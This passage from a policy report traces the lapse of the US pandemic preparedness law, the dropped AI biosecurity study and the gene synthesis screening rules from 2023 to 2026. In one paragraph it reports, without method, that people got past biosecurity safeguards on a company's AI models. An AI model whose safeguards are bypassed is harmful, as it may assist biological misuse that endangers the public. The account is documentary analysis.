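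The rule for grantees was closer to the Securing Gene Synthesis Act than to section 405. *Brownley Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, published by Congresswoman Brownley's office, includes a statement from Markey that the order advanced safety measures he had put in that bill. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, which none of the July bills had attempted. It set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

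President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The National Academies study, which the Department of Defense had commissioned, continued because the contract was already in place. The report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, came out in March 2025. A committee of outside experts reviewed published research and heard from specialists, then considered separately what AI tools could contribute to designing biological molecules, modifying existing pathogens and designing new viruses.

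The committee found that existing tools could help design relatively simple biological molecules, including toxins, but that none could design a new virus. It gave the shortage of suitable training data as a main reason, and stressed that making and testing any design would still be difficult. It also saw large benefits from the tools for disease surveillance and developing countermeasures. It recommended that agencies watch for new datasets and capabilities that would change the risk, and decide in advance how to respond.

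The committee's finding that no AI tool can design a virus soon stopped being a safe summary of the evidence. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of them worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, and the committee's point about laboratory work still stands.

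The National Academies report is a partial substitute for the section 407 study. It covered the biological part of the assessment thoroughly and gave recommendations, but it concentrated on tools trained on biological data, whereas section 407 had singled out large language models. It did not cover chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, which Homeland Security addressed in an evaluation completed in April 2024. The executive order had not asked the National Academies to describe each HHS agency's role, summarize federal activities or identify gaps in responsibility, so the section 407 items most specific to public health preparedness were largely not addressed. The order also did not require HHS to report to Congress a year later.

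### Official assessments in 2025 and 2026

Congress was still asking about these gaps at the end of 2025. On December 17, Pannu (2025), who tracks AI advances in biology, gave a House subcommittee recommendations for reducing AI's biosafety and biosecurity risks. Crenshaw, a cosponsor of H.R. 4704, asked how AI could help researchers and industry identify biosecurity risks, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*. Section 407 would have covered both subjects, since it addressed protection from threats as well as their development.

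The Congressional Research Service brief of November 2026 reports that some developers expect AI to speed up the biosciences, while others play down what current applications can do. It adds that an AI-generated design may not work at all. It also describes a September 2026 report from the AI company Anthropic that people had bypassed biosecurity safeguards on its models. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. The episode is evidence that safeguards can fail, but it does not show that anyone came closer to a weapon.

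The brief is clearer about law. Congress has not passed broad regulation of AI, and the only biosafety and biosecurity rules with enforceable legal penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of dangerous agents and toxins. Two White House policies from 2026 fill some of the space:

- The July policy on high-risk life sciences research applies when researchers plan to create or modify a dangerous agent on the basis of computer-based work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models that could design new agents, unless an entity of concern is involved, such as a country of concern.
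- The November 5 policy on DNA and RNA synthesis requires recipients of federal life science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers, which must verify both customers and sequences. NIST is to write the standards and tests.

The November policy is considerably stronger than section 405, which relied on voluntary guidance, but its purchasing rule applies only to recipients of federal funding. Earlier in 2026, a group of scientists, AI companies and biotechnology developers had asked Congress to make screening mandatory. DNA suppliers and their customers must comply with the policy, but the developers of the AI models that design the sequences may not have to.

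## How renewal failed in 2024 and where it stands in December 2026

All three bills were still waiting for a floor vote when the deadline passed on September 30, 2023. Annual appropriations could keep the state and hospital grants going, but could not extend the powers that had expiration dates.

Congress dealt with both in March 2024 through two spending laws. Public Law 118-47 funded the grants for fiscal year 2024, and section 103 of Public Law 118-42 extended the seven sunset provisions to December 31, 2024. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that June that the extension gave Congress a new deadline for acting on PAHPA. The deadline fell three days before the 118th Congress ended, so the last weeks of the session were the obvious time for a deal.

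In June the House and Senate still disagreed about whether the law should cover drug shortages, which had their own title in S. 2333. Congress also had new potential threats to consider, including H5N1 bird flu and clade I mpox.

### The package of December 17, 2024

Negotiators reached a compromise in December and put it in a continuing resolution. House Republicans released the 1,547-page text on December 17, three days before government funding ran out. The resolution would have kept the government funded through March 14, 2025 and provided more than $100 billion in disaster aid (Elkind, 2024, *Congress unveils bill to avert Friday government shutdown*). It also contained much unrelated legislation, on subjects from hotel fees to blockchain.

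The bill, H.R. 10445, included the PAHPA renewal as Title VI of its health division. The title shared the Senate bill's name, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act, and drew on the bills from both chambers. It is less certain how long the renewal would have lasted, but Edelman Global Advisory's *The House and Senate Return for the Final Week*, a consultancy's summary of the deal, lists two years for PAHPA and five for the opioid programs. A two-year renewal starting in fiscal year 2025 would have expired on September 30, 2026, so Congress would already be late with the next one.

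The table of contents from U.S. Congress (2024) gives a good idea of which parts of the 2023 bills the negotiators kept.

| Subject in the 2023 debate | Section of the December 2024 package |
|---|---|
| State preparedness grants | 612 |
| Hospital grants | 613 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 625 |
| Countermeasures for viruses with pandemic potential | 626 |
| Biocontainment laboratories | 629 |
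| Research involving countries of concern | 629A |
| Advisory committees | 633 |
| Priority review vouchers for countermeasures | 641 |
| FDA powers over drug shortages | No heading |
| Screening of synthetic DNA | No heading |
| National Academies study of AI | No heading |

The package dropped the drug shortage title, so Republicans had largely won the argument over scope. It also restored Cassidy's vouchers in some form and included items that appeared new and had played little part in the House dispute, such as a pilot program for state medical stockpiles and a section on testing wastewater for pathogens.

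### The AI study was already gone

The AI and gene synthesis sections appear to have dropped out before the package collapsed. The July 2023 Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2023) covered biocontainment laboratories in section 404, gene synthesis in 405, research in countries of concern in 406, and an AI study in 407. The December 2024 package includes the biocontainment laboratories and repeats the heading of section 406 word for word as section 629A. The negotiators therefore seem to have gone through this part of the Senate bill and left out sections 405 and 407.

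Headings are not conclusive, because a sentence on AI could sit inside a broader section, such as the one on the National Health Security Strategy, where the Markey–Budd bill would have allowed a summary of its assessment. But a full National Academies study with its own contract and reporting dates would probably have had a heading. The package gave one to a different National Academies study, on prizes, in section 634.

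We can only guess why the negotiators left the two sections out. The most likely reason is that HHS's revised screening guidance and the National Academies study under President Biden's executive order had made the sections look partly redundant. But leaving them out also meant losing the HHS report to Congress, which the order did not replace.

The collapse of the December deal prevented PAHPA's renewal, but it probably was not what stopped the AI study, which had already been dropped.

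### Four days in December

On December 18, the day after the text came out, Elon Musk repeatedly attacked the package on X. Donald Trump, then president-elect, also opposed it. He wanted a shorter bill without the concessions to Democrats, and he wanted Congress to deal with the federal debt limit at the same time. House Republican leaders dropped the deal, including the PAHPA reauthorization.

House leaders brought a replacement bill, H.R. 10515, to the floor on December 19. It left out the PAHPA renewal and added a two-year suspension of the debt limit. According to the Congressional Record, Rep. Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Appropriations Committee, moved to pass it under suspension of the rules, the procedure the House had used to pass PAHPA in 2019. That procedure requires a two-thirds vote, and the bill failed 174 to 235.

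Some Democrats wanted the original agreement back. Rep. Erica Lee Carter of Texas complained on the floor that it had been "bipartisan and bicameral" and that leaders had pulled it "at the eleventh hour", according to the Congressional Record.

Cole returned on December 20 with H.R. 10545, the American Relief Act, which left out the debt limit. The House passed it 366 to 34, according to Voteview's *118th Congress > House > Vote 1235* (2024). The Senate passed it that night, and it became law on December 21 as Public Law 118-158. It kept the stopgap funding and the disaster aid. The version in the Congressional Record (2024) still has a division on health, but that division contains only short extensions for PAHPA.

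ASTHO's *December* (2024), a funding update for members of the association of state and territorial health officials, reported that the law extended some PAHPA authorities through March 31, 2025. The update called it unfortunate that reauthorization left out the state and hospital grants. The stopgap still funded the grants, so the officials had lost only the multiyear authorization and any changes that came with it.

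H.R. 10445 died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB10445* (2024). H.R. 4420, H.R. 4421 and S. 2333 expired when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025. None of the three had received a floor vote in the 17 months since the committees approved them.

### A second attempt in March 2025

On March 6, 2025, Senators Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders introduced much of the December 2024 health package as a standalone bill, S. 891, the *Bipartisan Health Care Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Its PAHPA title has the same section headings as the December version, and none of them is about AI or gene synthesis.

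Wyden and Sanders tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, objected without giving a reason, according to HRS (2025), a society of heart rhythm specialists that was following the bill because of its Medicare payments. The Senate could still pass the bill, but only by using floor time, which the majority leadership had no obligation to provide.

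Although the bill's title called it bipartisan and its text came from a bipartisan deal, its two sponsors were a Democrat and an independent who votes with the Democrats. LegiScan's *US SB891* (2025) lists no action after March 6, when the Senate referred the bill to the Finance Committee rather than to HELP.

### Repeated short extensions

Congress had meanwhile found another vehicle for the sunsets. House appropriators published a full-year continuing resolution on March 8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025*. It became Public Law 119-4 a week later. The sequence up to that point was:

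| Law | Enacted | New end date for expiring PAHPA powers |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 118-42 | March 9, 2024 | December 31, 2024 |
| Public Law 118-158, the American Relief Act | December 21, 2024 | March 31, 2025 |
| Public Law 119-4 | March 15, 2025 | September 30, 2025 |

The third law, like the first, covered seven provisions. When the Congressional Research Service updated its overview in August 2025, those provisions were still due to end on September 30, 2025. None of these laws changed the policy content of PAHPA.

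The 2025 law also funded most of HHS at the previous year's level, but in August it was still unclear how much particular PAHPA programs would receive. By then the programs faced a more direct threat than the lapse, because the Trump administration had proposed in its fiscal year 2026 budget to eliminate some of ASPR's programs and move others to CDC or to a new Assistant Secretary for a Healthy Future. Some of these changes might have needed new legislation.

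Congress passed a regular health appropriation for 2026 as Public Law 119-75. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, written for the 2027 bill, uses that law's amounts as its baseline and lists preparedness among the areas the bill supports. Annual funding thus continued into a third year after the lapse, although some preparedness programs may not have kept their share.

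### What the lapse has cost

The main complaint is about uncertainty. Rep. Lori Trahan's office argues that the expiry of PAHPA's core authorities in 2023 created uncertainty for health agencies, private partners and countermeasure supply chains. This is plausible, particularly for companies that rely on the disclosure exemption, because a countermeasure takes years to develop and each of the three extensions in the table lasted less than ten months, one of them only three. But uncertainty is hard to measure, and it is even harder to separate the effect of the lapse from that of the proposed budget cuts.

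ASPR's own accounts from 2026 are evidence that much of the system carried on. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) describes regular meetings of senior leaders from the agencies that set countermeasure priorities. The PHEMCE dates from 2006, and Congress wrote it into law in the 2019 renewal. It still decides which threats are priorities, using intelligence about adversaries and assessments of how new pathogens might emerge. The PHEMCE did not need a renewal to keep meeting, though H.R. 4421 would have given it an advisory committee.

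ASPR's *A Promise Kept on Saipan* (2026) describes a more concrete case. Super Typhoon Sinlaku struck the Northern Mariana Islands in 2026 and flooded one of the two dialysis centers on Saipan. Patients with kidney failure are in danger after about five days without treatment. ASPR's regional coordinators had already built links between the facilities, and the island's public health care system, the Commonwealth Healthcare Corporation, took in the flooded center's patients. When the corporation then lost power, the coordinators worked with the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Army Corps of Engineers to get it one of the few generators on the island. ASPR reports that no patient died.

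ASPR credits PAHPA with giving the Assistant Secretary the authority to use staff in this way. This is ASPR's account of its own success, not an independent evaluation, but it shows a PAHPA power in use three years after the law had supposedly expired. It provides less evidence about the parts of the system that depend on private companies, where the sunsets mattered most.

On this evidence, the lapse did limited damage to day-to-day operations. It probably did more harm by leaving a program for viruses with pandemic potential and a plan for diagnostic tests without the mandate that renewal would have given them. Congress had agreed on both, at least in committee.

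### AI bills outside the renewal

The main renewal text had no AI heading, so AI provisions went back to separate bills. Budd introduced an AI strategy bill in February 2025, taking the same approach as his S. 2346 from 2023. In the House, H.R. 4165 dealt with tracing the origins of biological threats, which is a different task from the section 407 study.

Work on a full renewal also continued, but slowly. Interested groups answered a request for comments in February 2026, and a new House bill appeared nine months later.

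### The Trahan–Dunn bill

Trahan and Rep. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and physician, introduced that bill, the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act, on November 24, 2026. Trahan had opposed the House package in 2023. The new bill had sponsors from both parties from the start, unlike Hudson's bills.

U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) describes a fairly traditional renewal. Its stated aims are to:

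- support state and local health departments and hospitals;
- develop and deploy medical countermeasures;
- strengthen the Strategic National Stockpile;
- improve coordination among federal agencies;
- reinforce congressional oversight of preparedness.

AI is not on this list, nor is it among the threats the sponsors cited as reasons to act. Trahan mentioned measles and flu, while Dunn pointed to new Ebola strains, reports of a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions. The announcement does refer to biological threats and "other emerging health threats", and a bill with those aims could include an AI assessment. But none of the sponsors' stated aims would revive section 407.

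The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, only 40 days after the bill was introduced, and no Senate companion seems to have followed by early December. A new bill could hardly pass committee and both chambers through the ordinary process in that time. Like the 2024 renewal, it would need to be included in a year-end law, or its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January.
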